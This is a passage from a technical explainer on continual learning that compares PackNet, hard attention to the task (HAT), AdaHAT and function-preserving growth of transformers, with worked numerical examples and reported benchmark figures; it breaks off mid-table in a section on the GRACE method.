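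Mallya and Lazebnik freeze the biases and all four normalisation values after the first round of pruning and retraining. They could instead have stored a separate set for each task and loaded it with the mask. They found that separate normalisation values improved accuracy and separate biases made no noticeable difference, but they chose freezing because it is simpler and needs no extra storage.

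The training algorithm can also change a frozen weight. Many algorithms carry over momentum from earlier steps or shrink all weights at each step, so a weight may change even when its current gradient is zero. *TSN-Affinity* (Żurek, Faber and colleagues, 2026) therefore restores the protected weights to their old values after every training step. Its single-network version forgot nothing on five Atari games. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, however, it lost an average of 0.86 points of reward on the earlier tasks, despite the same protection. Parameters outside the masks had probably changed, since the method makes freezing unmasked layers optional. A developer who relies on exact preservation should compare the network's outputs on old tasks before and after an update, because a correct mask does not guarantee that they stay the same.

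### Why pruning whole filters left little room

Mallya and Lazebnik also tried removing whole filters, the groups of weights that each produce one output of a layer. In this version, old filters receive no input from new ones, so one pass through the network can compute the outputs for every task.

Pruning whole filters could remove only 4,000 of VGG-16's 12,416 filters without a substantial loss of accuracy on ImageNet, and 3,730 of those were in the fully connected layers near the output. This freed few weights in the lower layers, where new tasks gained most from training. The network had room for only one extra task and learned it poorly. The error on birds was 35.73%, compared with 24.23% under weight pruning and 36.76% when training only the output layer. Hard attention to the task, the subject of the next section, also masks whole units but learns the masks during training.

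### Longer sequences

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) compared 18 methods on ten radar-signal recognition tasks, scoring each by F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms into a percentage. After five passes through each task's data, PackNet had forgotten essentially nothing but scored only 58.9%. Elastic weight consolidation, which only discourages changes to important weights, scored 59.3%, and replay with 5,120 stored examples scored 67.3%. A network trained on all the tasks together reached 73.0%. Separate networks, each trained on one task, averaged about 78%, weighted by the number of signal types. Because PackNet forgot so little, nearly all of its shortfall must have arisen while it was learning the tasks.

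The number of tasks alone does not predict such a shortfall. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity-Agnostic Parameter Isolation for Continual Graph Learning*, tested PackNet on graphs, which are data made of linked items. PackNet forgot nothing on any of eight datasets. On the longest sequence, with 35 tasks, it averaged 97.1%, close to the 98.5% of joint training. On a sequence of only ten tasks about molecules, it averaged 41.1%, compared with 63.5% for joint training and 43.3% for a network with no protection against forgetting. On that sequence, PackNet lost more by learning new tasks poorly than it gained by preserving the old ones.

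Isolation also uses weights less efficiently than joint training. In *A Study on Efficiency in Continual Learning Inspired by Human Learning*, PackNet needed up to 3.32 times as many weights to match a network trained on all the handwritten-digit tasks together. The disadvantage grew with the share of weights reserved for future tasks.

### Recent changes to the fixed budget

Several recent methods keep the frozen weights but divide the network less rigidly. *Parameter-efficient Continual Learning for Enhancing Plasticity without Forgetting under Limited Model Capacity* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces PackNet's fixed pruning percentage with one that a learned controller sets for each task. According to the paper's supplement, the controller's inputs are the number of classes, the visual complexity of the images, how easily the classes can be told apart, and the latest pruning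 rate and accuracy. The method also selects which frozen weights to reuse. It raised average accuracy by up to 7.67%, and by up to 14.92% on later complex tasks, which suffer most under PackNet.

Żurek and colleagues combine isolation with growth. Their system compares a new task with the earlier ones, then either places it in an existing copy of the network or starts a new copy. Inside a copy, the new task can reuse selected frozen weights. Without reuse, five tasks that each take half of the remaining space fill 96.9% of one copy. On a short sequence of Atari games, a single copy still reached 87.5% of the target scores on average, and using four copies brought only a small gain, to 89.7%.

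Masks alone save no computation, because most implementations still run the whole network and multiply the switched-off weights by zero. Xiao and colleagues instead extract a compact network for each task and run it separately. On one image dataset, this cut the time per training pass from PackNet's 6.4 seconds to between 3.1 and 3.3.

None of these changes settles what to do when the space runs out. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that standard training, pruning and retraining procedures give no rule for what to keep when resources are too limited to keep everything. One response is to relax the separation between tasks. *SPARS* (2026) still assigns weights to tasks but penalises changes to important weights instead of forbidding all changes. *Harmonizing the Past, Present, and Future* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents PaRSP, a method for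 language models that trains roughly 5% to 17% of the network for each task and confines the changes to directions that earlier tasks did not use. It needs no task label when the model is in use. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.2 points over a sequence of 15 text datasets, but by 6.3 points over a more varied sequence of eight. Its developers acknowledge that the unused directions may eventually run out.

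Another response is to release old weights. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, protect only 1% of a language model's weights at a time and choose them afresh every 500 training steps. Weights that were in both the first and last protected sets made up 44.7% of all the weights in either set. For sets of equal size, this means that about 38% of the originally protected weights had been replaced, not more than half, as the paper concludes. On the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3, changing the protected set scored 7.98 out of 10 on average across five tasks, compared with 7.68 for keeping it fixed. Protecting 2% or more lowered the score. The protected share never grows, so this method cannot fill the network as PackNet does. However, it does not preserve old weights exactly, because 99% of the weights can change at any moment and the remaining 1% may lose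 their protection later.

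## Hard attention to the task, and what happens when the masks fill up

With PackNet, the developer fixes in advance what percentage of the weights each task keeps. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task* (Serrà, Surís and colleagues, 2018) introduced HAT, a method in which training determines each task's share. HAT masks whole units instead of single weights, and it learns the masks and the weights at the same time. A unit is one output of a layer, either a neuron or a filter in an image network. "Attention" here means a switch on each unit and has little to do with the attention layers of language models.

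HAT and PackNet both need a task label and give each task its own output layer. Of the two, only HAT can switch off old units that don't help a new task.

### Learning the masks

For every task, each unit has a number e, which training adjusts along with the weights. The network multiplies the unit's output by a gate

a = σ(s·e)

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and s is a scale shared by all units. A gate near 1 leaves the unit on, and a gate near 0 switches it off.

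HAT uses a gradual gate rather than a true on/off switch because training works by small steps, and a small change in e would nearly always leave such a switch where it was. Each pass through the data begins with s at 1/s_max and raises it steadily to s_max, which is 400 by default. For a unit with e = 0.5, the gate starts at 0.5003, reaches 0.62 when s is 1 and 0.993 when s is 10. The gate for a unit with e = −0.5 moves towards 0 in the same way. In early trials the values of e hardly changed, because a nearly closed or nearly open gate barely responds to them. Serrà and colleagues therefore enlarge the gradients of e.

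In use, s stays at s_max, so the gates are almost binary. With s_max at 400, a gate lies between 0.01 and 0.99 only if e is within about 0.011 of zero. With s_max at 25, that range widens to 0.18 on either side of zero, and more units end up partly open. A higher s_max therefore better protects old weights from being changed by later tasks.

### Which weights freeze

After each task, HAT records for every unit the highest gate value that any task so far has given it. Call this record m. During the next task, HAT multiplies the gradient of the weight from unit j to unit i by

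1 − min(mᵢ, mⱼ)

A weight freezes only when earlier tasks use the units at both ends of it. If they use only one of those units, their masks switch off the other, so changing the weight doesn't affect those tasks.

Take a lower layer with units A, B and C and an upper layer with units P, Q and R, joined by nine weights. The first task uses A, B and P, which freezes the weights from A to P and from B to P. The second task uses B, C, P and Q. It can read the frozen weight from B to P, and it trains the weights from B to Q, C to P and C to Q. Afterwards, the nine weights stand as follows:

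| | To P | To Q | To R |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | Frozen after task 1 | Frozen after task 2 | Free |
| From B | Frozen after task 1 | Frozen after task 2 | Free |
| From C | Frozen after task 2 | Frozen after task 2 | Free |

Suppose that A outputs 1 and B outputs 2 on some input to the first task, and that both of their weights into P are 1. P then receives 3. If training on the second task sets the weight from C to P to 5, P still receives 3 on that input, because C's gate for the first task is 0. The protection is incomplete if the gate is only close to 0. For example, if the gate is 0.01 and C would output 4 without it, P receives 3.2.

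The example also shows some wasted capacity, because the weight from A to Q freezes even though neither task uses it. The first task switches off Q and the second switches off A, but the record m keeps only the highest gate value for each unit, not which task it came from.

Unit masks take little storage. The main network in Serrà and colleagues' experiments has 7.1 million weights but only 4,544 units to mask. If the gates are rounded to 0 or 1, the masks for eight tasks take about 4.5 kilobytes, compared with 2.7 megabytes for PackNet's record of 3 bits per weight.

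### Saving room for later tasks

Without a penalty for using units, the first task could switch on every one. HAT adds a penalty to the training error, equal to c times the share of still-free units that the current task turns on. In the example, C, Q and R are free before the second task, which uses two of them, so the share is 2/3. At the default c of 0.75, the penalty is 0.5. Reusing B and P adds no penalty, so training favors building new tasks on old features.

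A high c makes each task compact but can lower its accuracy, while a low c lets early tasks use too much of the network. Serrà and colleagues found that values of c from 0.1 to 2.5 and of s_max from 25 to 800 worked reasonably well. Even with the same c, different tasks can use very different shares of the weights. With c at 1.5 and each task trained alone, the network used 1.2% of its weights to reach 99.4% accuracy on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, it used 21.4% and accuracy fell from 52.7% to 49.1%.

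*HAT-CL* (Duan, 2023), a software library that reimplements the method, changes the penalty so that it applies only once a task takes more than 1/T of a layer's free units, where T is the number of tasks. This divides the layer's capacity more evenly among tasks, but the developer has to know T beforehand.

### Results on eight datasets

Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets in random order, including digits, faces, traffic signs and clothing, and repeated the experiment ten times. They scored each method by a forgetting ratio:

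ρ = (A − A_random) / (A_joint − A_random) − 1

Here A is the accuracy on a task after the sequence so far, A_random is the accuracy of guessing, and A_joint is the accuracy of a network trained on the same tasks together. A ratio of 0 means the method is as accurate as joint training, and −1 means it is as accurate as guessing. If guessing is 10% accurate, joint training 90% and the method 85%, the ratio is about −0.06.

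| Method | After 1 task | After 2 tasks | After 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Progressive network | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| PathNet (searches for a path through fixed modules) | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| Training only the output layer after task 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.44 |
| Ordinary training | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.66 |

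Serrà and colleagues describe HAT's lead over the progressive network as a 45% reduction in forgetting. But a progressive network cannot forget, as they acknowledge, so its whole shortfall comes from learning the tasks less well. Almost all of that shortfall was present after the first task, before there was anything to forget. It arose because Serrà and colleagues limited every method to 7.1 million weights, so the progressive network had to divide that total into narrow columns from the start. The comparison shows that HAT makes better use of a fixed number of weights, but it provides little evidence about a progressive network that is free to grow.

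A later comparison gave a different ranking. Konishi, Kurokawa and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning*, tested both methods on several sequences of image tasks. Progressive networks averaged 56.7% and HAT 55.4% on the five sequences of dissimilar tasks. On the four sequences of similar tasks, such as handwriting from different people, HAT averaged 82.3% and progressive networks 78.6%.

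### What the masks reveal about capacity

The record m gives a running count of frozen weights, for the whole network or layer by layer. Serrà and colleagues also compare the masks of two tasks to find what percentage of the earlier task's weights the later one reuses, so a developer can see which earlier tasks a new one reuses weights from. The overlap doesn't show how much those weights affect the new task's answers. Average Fisher Sensitivity is meant to measure that effect in progressive networks.

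Masks also make it possible to remove a task. Duan trained an image network on five binary classification tasks, then erased the weights that only the first task used. Accuracy on that task fell from 99.65% to 50%, which is chance level, and accuracy on the other four did not change. The weights the first task shared with others remained, so the test does not prove that all trace of its training data is gone.

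Konishi and colleagues measured how quickly HAT froze the network in several of their experiments. HAT had no forgetting in any of them, so the gap between its accuracy and that of separate networks comes entirely from how well it learned each task.

| Sequence | Frozen after first task | Frozen halfway | Frozen at end | HAT accuracy | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 1.9% | 22.4% | 41.8% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
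| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 15.9% | 98.2% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 76.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 20 tasks | 0.2% | 21.1% | 38.6% | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet subset, 100 tasks | 23.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 45.3% | 49.3% |

How fast the network fills depends on more than the number of tasks. Two sequences of 20 tasks ended with 99.6% and 38.6% of the network frozen, partly because Konishi and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each sequence. The frozen share is also a poor predictor of accuracy. On the longest sequence, HAT learned the last 50 tasks with at most 0.2% of the weights still free, yet its average accuracy was only 4 points below that of separate networks. A new task can still choose among frozen units and train its own output layer, which may be enough when all the tasks use photographs with similar visual features. However, HAT fell further behind separate networks as the sequence went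 on, which the average hides.

### A full network and AdaHAT

Shuffled digits are a harder test of a full network, because each shuffle moves the pixels and makes old low-level features much less useful. *AdaHAT* (Wang, Bo and colleagues, 2026) trained HAT on 50 such tasks in turn. Average accuracy held up until about the eighth task, then dropped sharply when hardly any weights were free.

The eighth task is not a fixed limit. Wang and colleagues wanted to study full networks, so they used a small one, with about 233,000 weights below the output layers, and a weak penalty (c = 0.1). Serrà and colleagues had used c = 0.5 on the same kind of test, and even their smallest network, with about 100,000 weights, averaged 91.6% after ten tasks.

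Once a network is full, a developer can add units to it, as the next section describes, or reopen weights that earlier tasks hold. AdaHAT, which Wang and colleagues first published in 2024, reopens them slightly. It replaces HAT's choice between 0 and 1 with an adjustment rate, by which it multiplies each weight's gradient:

rate = r / (n + r), with r = α / (R + 0.1)

Here n is the number of earlier tasks that used the unit at one end of the weight or the unit at the other end, whichever number is smaller. R is HAT's penalty share, the proportion of free units that the current task is taking, and Wang and colleagues set α to 10⁻⁶. If no earlier task has used one of the two units, n is 0 and the rate is 1, so the weight trains normally. If R is 0.4, r is 2 × 10⁻⁶. A weight with n = 1 then has a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and one with n = 10 has a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. As R falls to 0, both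 rates rise fivefold.

The formula is meant to disturb old weights least when free space remains, and to disturb first the weights that the fewest tasks depend on. But R is an imperfect sign of free space. It is 1 when a first task takes the entire network, and also when only two units are free and the current task takes both. In the 50-task experiment, removing either R or n from the formula lowered accuracy, though both reduced versions still beat HAT.

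After 20 shuffled-digit tasks, AdaHAT averaged 79.9% accuracy and HAT 67.6%. AdaHAT's backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the network learned them, was −14.7 points, compared with −0.1 for HAT. These figures imply that AdaHAT averaged about 94% on tasks it had just learned, and HAT about 68%. When the network fills up, HAT does worse on new tasks, where a developer is likely to look for problems, while much of AdaHAT's loss is on old tasks that the developer may have tested long before.

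Rates of about a millionth seem too small to cause so much forgetting. The training algorithm, Adam, may explain this, though Wang and colleagues do not discuss it. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor has little effect until they become comparable to a small constant in the divisor, usually 10⁻⁸. For a weight whose gradients are steadily around 10⁻⁴, a rate of 10⁻⁵ would still leave about 9% of the normal step. The same rate would leave a hundred-thousandth of the step under plain gradient descent, which Serrà and colleagues used. If this is right, the best α depends on the training algorithm, and a developer cannot tell from α alone how much the weights will change.

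The best α also depends on the length of the task sequence. At 10⁻⁵, AdaHAT forgot too much, while at 10⁻⁷ it did well at first but declined after about 15 tasks. A developer who does not know how many updates will come therefore has the same problem choosing α as choosing PackNet's pruning percentage.

Konishi and colleagues' own method, SPG, relaxes the protection further by replacing unit masks with an importance score between 0 and 1 for each weight. The score is based on how strongly a change to the weight would affect the network's outputs, and training multiplies the weight's gradient by one minus the score. After 20 CIFAR-100 tasks, only 5.2% of the weights were completely frozen, compared with 99.6% under HAT. SPG's accuracy averaged 75.9%, about 4 points more than HAT's, and fell by 5.9 points on earlier tasks. On the 100-task sequence, SPG averaged 58.1% to HAT's 45.3% and lost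 only 1.2 points on earlier tasks. Reopening weights can thus raise average accuracy, but it no longer preserves performance on earlier tasks exactly.

### Forgetting that the masks should have prevented

Wang and colleagues also tested HAT on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks, using ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. HAT forgot almost as much as a version that used the same masks without freezing.

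| Method | Shuffled digits: final accuracy | Shuffled digits: backward transfer | CIFAR-100: final accuracy | CIFAR-100: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.6% | −68.1 | 24.3% | −54.0 |
| HAT's masks without freezing | 48.8% | −49.7 | 32.4% | −48.8 |
| HAT | 67.6% | −0.1 | 32.4% | −45.6 |

Freezing removed practically all the forgetting on digits but almost none on photographs. Wang and colleagues group HAT with the methods that favour stability and do not explain the exception on photographs. The explanations below are therefore conjecture, though other experiments limit which ones are plausible.

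Konishi and colleagues' HAT had no forgetting on CIFAR-100 split into the same number of tasks, using AlexNet, an older and simpler image network, so the photographs themselves are not the cause. Some ResNets are also suitable. In Duan's experiment with five tasks from a related dataset, a ResNet's score on each task stayed the same to two decimal places through all later training.

Batch normalisation is the most likely cause, since its running averages can drift even when the weights are frozen. Pham, Liu and Hoi (2022) found that this drift increases forgetting. ResNet-18 normally has batch normalisation after every convolutional layer. HAT's gradient rule doesn't cover the averages, and Wang and colleagues don't mention keeping separate copies for each task. Their digit network had only fully connected layers and may have had no such averages. Duan's library keeps separate normalisation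 layers for each task. Masana (2021), in *Ternary Feature Masks Zero Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*, also stores two normalisation numbers per unit for each task.

Adam could also have moved weights that HAT was supposed to freeze. If a gate is at 0.999 instead of 1, a thousandth of the gradient gets through, and Adam may enlarge it again. In the guide to the HAT-CL library, *Redesigned Hard-Attention-to-the-Task for Continual Learning* (2023), Duan recommends resetting the training algorithm after each task so that momentum does not carry over, and warns against weight decay. Wang and colleagues did switch off weight decay for HAT. But they also trained the digit network with Adam, for a similar number of steps per task (roughly 940, against 800 for the photographs), and it hardly forgot. Adam alone is therefore unlikely to explain the forgetting, unless small leaks add up over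 ResNet-18's many layers.

A third possibility involves the shortcuts in residual networks like ResNet-18, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. A unit that the later layer's mask switches off can therefore still carry a signal from the earlier layer. If the software checks only the later layer's mask, it will treat the weights that receive this signal as free and overwrite them. Duan describes hand-written versions of HAT as prone to error, and built the library to handle such additions.

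The published figures may also contain a mistake. Wang and colleagues report forward transfer, which compares each task's score just after learning with that of a separate network. Combined with the other columns, the CIFAR-100 results for ordinary training, Learning without Forgetting and a network frozen after its first task imply that separate networks score 73% to 78%, but HAT's results imply about 94%. If the error is only in HAT's backward transfer, HAT still lost roughly 24 to 29 points. It is also odd that, on the digits, a version of HAT that multiplied protected gradients by random factors between 0 and 1 reportedly lost only 0.3 points, when a version with no protection lost 49.7.

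A developer can distinguish most of these explanations by saving the weights that HAT lists as frozen, training the next task and comparing the weights before and after. If they have changed, the cause is Adam or leaky gates. If they are identical but the answers on old tasks have still changed, the cause is something the list leaves out, such as the normalisation values or weights behind a shortcut. Restoring the old normalisation values and testing again would show whether they are responsible.

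## Inserting new blocks into a trained transformer

When a network has no free units, a developer can add new ones. Most language models are transformers, whose structure makes this fairly easy. A transformer represents each token (a word or word fragment) as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of blocks. Each block takes the list x, computes a change B(x) and outputs x + B(x). Inside the block, attention brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP processes each token separately through a wide layer of units. A block's output has the same form as its input, so a new block can go anywhere in the stack. Every input passes through the new block, so the enlarged model needs no task label.

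### Growing without changing the output

In function-preserving growth, the new weights leave the model's outputs unchanged at the moment of addition. There are three common ways to achieve this:

- **A closed gate.** The new block outputs x + αB(x), and the developer sets α to 0, which leaves x.
- **Zeroed output weights.** The block's change is B(x) = V·h(x), where h(x) is what the block computes internally and V is its last weight matrix. With V = 0, the change is zero whatever h(x) is.
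- **Duplicated units.** The developer copies units in an existing layer and halves the outgoing weights of both the originals and the copies.

Suppose a layer has two units that output 3 and 1 on some input, with outgoing weights of 2 and 4. The layer's result is 3·2 + 1·4 = 10. If the developer duplicates both units and halves the outgoing weights, the result is still 3·1 + 3·1 + 1·2 + 1·2 = 10. This works for every input because a copy always outputs the same number as its original. If the developer instead adds a block that computes 7 and sets its gate to 0, the result is 10 + 0·7 = 10.

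*Exact Network Surgery* (Khemais, 2026) proves that a new block can never learn if it starts with both a closed gate and zeroed output weights. The block adds α·v·h to the output, where α is the gate, v is the output weights and h is the block's hidden activation. The effect of a small change in α is proportional to v·h, and the effect of a small change in v is proportional to α·h. If only α is zero, the first training step moves α, and the block's other weights start training from the second step. If α and v are both zero, neither change has any effect, so training never moves them. In Khemais's test, such a block stayed at exactly zero for 600 steps. The error still fell because the rest of the network kept improving, so the falling error did not reveal that the new block was useless.

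Khemais compared 1,600 output scores before and after inserting a gated block, and they matched to the last bit. An exact match on real hardware requires that the block produce no infinite values, since a computer cannot evaluate zero times infinity, and that the software add numbers in a fixed order, which some graphics-card programs do not. Lengthening the list of numbers that passes between blocks can also change the outputs, because transformers repeatedly divide that list by the average size of its entries, which depends on how many there are. *Gate-Zero Growth* (Lok, 2026) reports that widening a small transformer from 384 to 512 numbers per token changed some output scores by as much as 13.2, while adding blocks to the same model changed none.

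### Frozen weights, changed answers

These guarantees no longer hold once the new weights start training. Lok trained a 12-block model with 253 million weights on Wikipedia articles, then added 36 gated copies of its blocks after the originals, for a total of 857 million weights. Lok next trained the enlarged model on novels and, in some runs, then on computer code. Lok measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, so lower is better.

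A revised version of the paper, *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, reports that perplexity on novels rose from 28 to 481 after training on code. The original weights stayed frozen, but the model had learned about novels in the new blocks, which were then trained on code. The increase is therefore ordinary catastrophic forgetting in weights that were free to change. The 481 is from the worst of three runs, and the other two ended at 459 and 437.

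The Wikipedia result is a better test of freezing. After the new blocks had trained on novels, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 25.9 to between 92 and 93 in all three runs, although none of the original weights had changed. The old blocks still passed on exactly the same numbers, but the new blocks altered them before they reached the output layer. In the example above, if training opens the gate to 0.5 while the block still computes 7, the result becomes 13.5 instead of 10.

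Freezing old weights therefore does not preserve behaviour if new blocks process every input. A progressive network avoids this problem because each old column keeps its own output, but Lok's model has only one output. Closing all 36 gates would restore the original model exactly but also remove everything learned since. The adapters in the next section can be switched off in a similar way.

Two other experiments support this conclusion. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) added layers with zeroed output weights to a frozen language model, and its score on an old task fell sharply as they added more layers. In *SCALE*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA Pro, an earlier method that inserts trainable blocks between frozen ones. They taught a small model facts about 50,000 invented people, then trained it on facts about 20,000 others. Within 200 steps of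 the second round of training, accuracy on the first group fell to about 15%, both with LLaMA Pro and in a model with no frozen weights.

### Two versions of one result

The earlier version of Lok's paper reported almost no forgetting. With the original weights frozen, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 25.92 to 25.96 after training on novels, compared with 92 to 93 in the revised version.

The earlier runs froze weights, but they also kept a tenth of the Wikipedia text and penalised the model whenever its predictions on that text departed from the original model's. Further tests in the same version suggest that this penalty was the main reason the model kept its original behaviour. With the penalty and no freezing, perplexity on Wikipedia fell to 23.93, and with neither it rose to 366. The near-zero figure is therefore not evidence that freezing alone preserves behaviour.

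If the revised experiments left out the penalty, that could explain why they show so much more forgetting. It would not explain why the model's perplexity on the novels was about 28.4 in both versions, since removing a constraint should also have helped the model learn them.

The model trained without freezing had better perplexity on Wikipedia than the original, but Lok points out that it no longer computed the same function. Perplexity is an average, so it can hide changes in individual answers.

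### What the 36 new directions measure

To find out what the new blocks had added, Lok opened each of the 36 gates very slightly and recorded how all the output scores changed on a short text, producing one list of changes per gate. If a list is a weighted sum of the others, its gate adds no new way of changing the output. The rank is the number of lists left after removing such lists one at a time. For example, if three gates changed two scores by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the rank would be 2, because the third list is the sum of the first two.

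The rank was 36 just after growth and stayed at 36 after every later round of training, including the run that ended at a perplexity of 481. Rank measures the model's room to change, one of the meanings of capacity distinguished earlier, rather than what the model has learned. The blocks kept this capacity but reused it during the training on code. Afterward, about 20 of the 36 directions were almost at right angles to those of a model trained only as far as the novels.

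Rank also counts two nearly identical directions as two. Lok therefore calculated an effective rank, which gives less weight to near-duplicates. It was 28.8 for copied blocks and 35.7 for randomly initialised ones, so copying an old block three times adds less variety than the rank alone suggests.

Lok also reports that the 36 directions are independent of anything the old weights can do, but the evidence for this is weaker. The test compared the directions with at most 1,024 random changes to the 253 million old weights, on two passages of no more than 128 tokens each. On so little text, changing the output layer alone can generally produce any pattern of scores. Comparing the directions with every possible change to the old weights would therefore probably show that none are new, even if the new blocks can do things on longer texts that the old ones cannot.

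The size of a gate also doesn't show how much a new block has changed the model. The change is the gate value, α, times the block's output, which can grow while the gate stays small. Khemais trained a new block at four speeds. The run with the smallest final gate, 0.108, changed the model more than five times as much as the run with the largest, 0.644, because the block's output had grown 45-fold. Khemais ran each setting only once, but the change is always the product of the two factors, so an auditor has to measure both.

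### Widening the layers

Adila and colleagues widen the MLPs by duplicating units and then train only the copies. Doubling every MLP in Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion weights, increases the number of weights by about 60%. They trained the widened model separately on translation, logical entailment, science questions and mathematics, and after each task tested it on WinoGrande, a set of questions about which of two things a sentence refers to.

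Ordinary finetuning on translation or entailment reduced the WinoGrande score to almost zero. The widened model learned the new tasks about as well, and its WinoGrande score barely changed. Widening only the nine or ten layers that changed most in a trial run of ordinary finetuning worked as well as widening them all, with half as many new weights. Mathematics was harder to learn. The model did better at it when the original units' incoming weights were also trained, but the WinoGrande score then declined gradually as more layers were widened.

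These results are encouraging, but a single test of old abilities is weak evidence. WinoGrande offers two options, so guessing should score about 50%. Adila and colleagues count only answers that match the expected text exactly, so a score near zero suggests that the finetuned model had stopped answering in the required form. The widened model may therefore have scored better partly because it kept the answer format. The test also does not measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

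The widened model partly preserved the original's internal workings. Attention consists of parallel units called heads. Adila and colleagues identified the ten heads that mattered most for a task before and after training. Five of the ten were the same in the widened model, compared with two or three after ordinary finetuning.

The halved weights also make this kind of growth harder to undo. In the two-unit example, the frozen originals supply 5 of the original 10 and the trainable copies supply the other 5. If training raises the copies' contribution to 8, the total becomes 13. Deleting the copies would leave 5, so the developer would also have to double the originals' outgoing weights to restore the old model.

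Adila and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over adding layers with zeroed outputs to their choice of starting values. But the two designs also place the new weights in different locations, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of either difference.

### One-way connections inside a transformer

Lee and colleagues, of Samsung SDS, lengthen the list that passes between blocks. If x stands for the old numbers and u for the new ones, each matrix W in the model becomes four:

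old part = W·x + W₁₂·u

new part = W₂₁·x + W₂₂·u

The SCALE-Preserve version freezes W and holds W₁₂ at zero. The new numbers can then depend on the old ones but cannot affect them, the same one-way rule that protects old columns in a progressive network. Lee and colleagues prove that the old part stays the same, but only for a simplified network without attention, MLPs or the normalisation that caused problems in Lok's widening test. In their experiments, the old part of the final list kept its direction throughout training, whereas in LLaMA Pro it shifted abruptly after about 1,000 steps.

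The model's answers can still change, because the output layer adds scores from the new numbers to scores from the old ones. Suppose the old numbers give one word a score of 5 and another a score of 4. If the new numbers add 0 and 2, the second word now has the higher total, 6 to 5. Ignoring the new scores would recover the old answer, but the model would also lose what it had newly learned.

Lee and colleagues trained a billion-parameter Llama model on 60 billion tokens of Korean web text, then averaged its scores on five English tests and three Korean ones. In the other two versions of SCALE, W₁₂ is trainable in the top 13 of the 16 original layers. SCALE-Route also selects a more protected or less protected calculation for each token.

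| Method | English average | Korean average |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.1 | 51.2 |
| All weights trained | 42.8 | 57.2 |
| LLaMA Pro | 44.6 | 55.8 |
| SCALE-Preserve | 46.1 | 53.1 |
| SCALE-Adapt | 46.2 | 55.1 |
| SCALE-Route | 46.5 | 55.5 |

Models trained with SCALE forgot less English than those trained with the other methods, but they also learned less Korean. SCALE-Preserve raised Korean scores by about 2 points, a third of the gain from training every weight. The English average fell by only 1 point, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 3.

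In the test on invented people, SCALE-Route still answered every question about the first group correctly after 4,000 steps, but its accuracy on those questions had dropped to 36.9% by the end of training. A developer who tested only early in training would have missed this forgetting.

### What growth costs and gains

Adding many new weights may improve a model only modestly. In Lok's earlier experiments, with the old weights frozen, adding 12 blocks (about 200 million weights) lowered perplexity on novels to 30.5, and adding 36 blocks (about 600 million) lowered it to 28.4. Training the old weights as well, under the preservation penalty, lowered it to 20.4, a larger improvement than tripling the number of new blocks gave.

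The benefit also depends on how long the original model has trained. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, fitted the results of more than 450 training runs with the formula

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃·log D₁) + E

Here L is the final error, D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens seen before and after growth, and E is the error that no amount of training removes. The other symbols are positive constants. A larger D₁ gives the enlarged model a better start but weakens the effect of D₂. For example, if the exponent on D₂ is −0.10, doubling D₂ removes about 7% of the avoidable error. If a larger D₁ has weakened the exponent to −0.05, doubling D₂ removes only about 3%.

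The pattern held for wider models and for models with extra copied layers. But Liew and Kato kept training their enlarged models on the same kind of data, so the formula does not directly predict how well new blocks learn an unfamiliar subject on top of frozen ones. Their growth experiments also used small models, with a billion weights or fewer. The warning is still relevant to anyone who plans to enlarge a small model, because developers now train such models on trillions of tokens.

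### Growing only when necessary

Adding blocks at every update may add many that the model does not need, so some systems grow only when a measurement shows that they should. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* traces the idea to Cascade-Correlation, a design from around 1990 that starts with no hidden units. It adds one whenever training stops reducing the error enough, then freezes that unit's incoming weights. It was meant for a single fixed task, so there were no earlier tasks to protect.

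Dynamically expandable networks, introduced in 2017, applied a similar trigger to continual learning. They first retrain the units most relevant to a new task and add more only if the error stays above a threshold. They also duplicate units to limit forgetting. *GROWN* (2021) keeps all old-task weights fixed. It starts from a small network, reuses old weights through a mask, and grows only if it misses an accuracy goal on the new task.

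Such triggers detect failure on the new task, and they depend on where the developer sets the goal. A strict goal makes the network grow often, while a loose one accepts poorly learned tasks. GRACE, a method that Garcia-Castañeda, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Assess, Compress*, developed for image classifiers, instead measures how full the existing network is. For each update it goes through three stages:

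1. **Grow.** It freezes the existing backbones, the networks that extract features from an image, and trains a new one on the new classes.
2. **Assess.** It calculates the effective rank of the features from the most recent backbone it has kept. A high value means that the backbone already uses most of its available dimensions.
3. **Compress.** If the value is below a threshold, it merges the new backbone into that earlier one. Otherwise it keeps both and freezes the earlier one permanently.

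Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues split 100 classes of photographs into a first group of 50 and 25 later groups of two. They compared GRACE with DER, which keeps a backbone for every update, and FOSTER, which always merges back into a single backbone.

| Method | Backbones at the end | Weights | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
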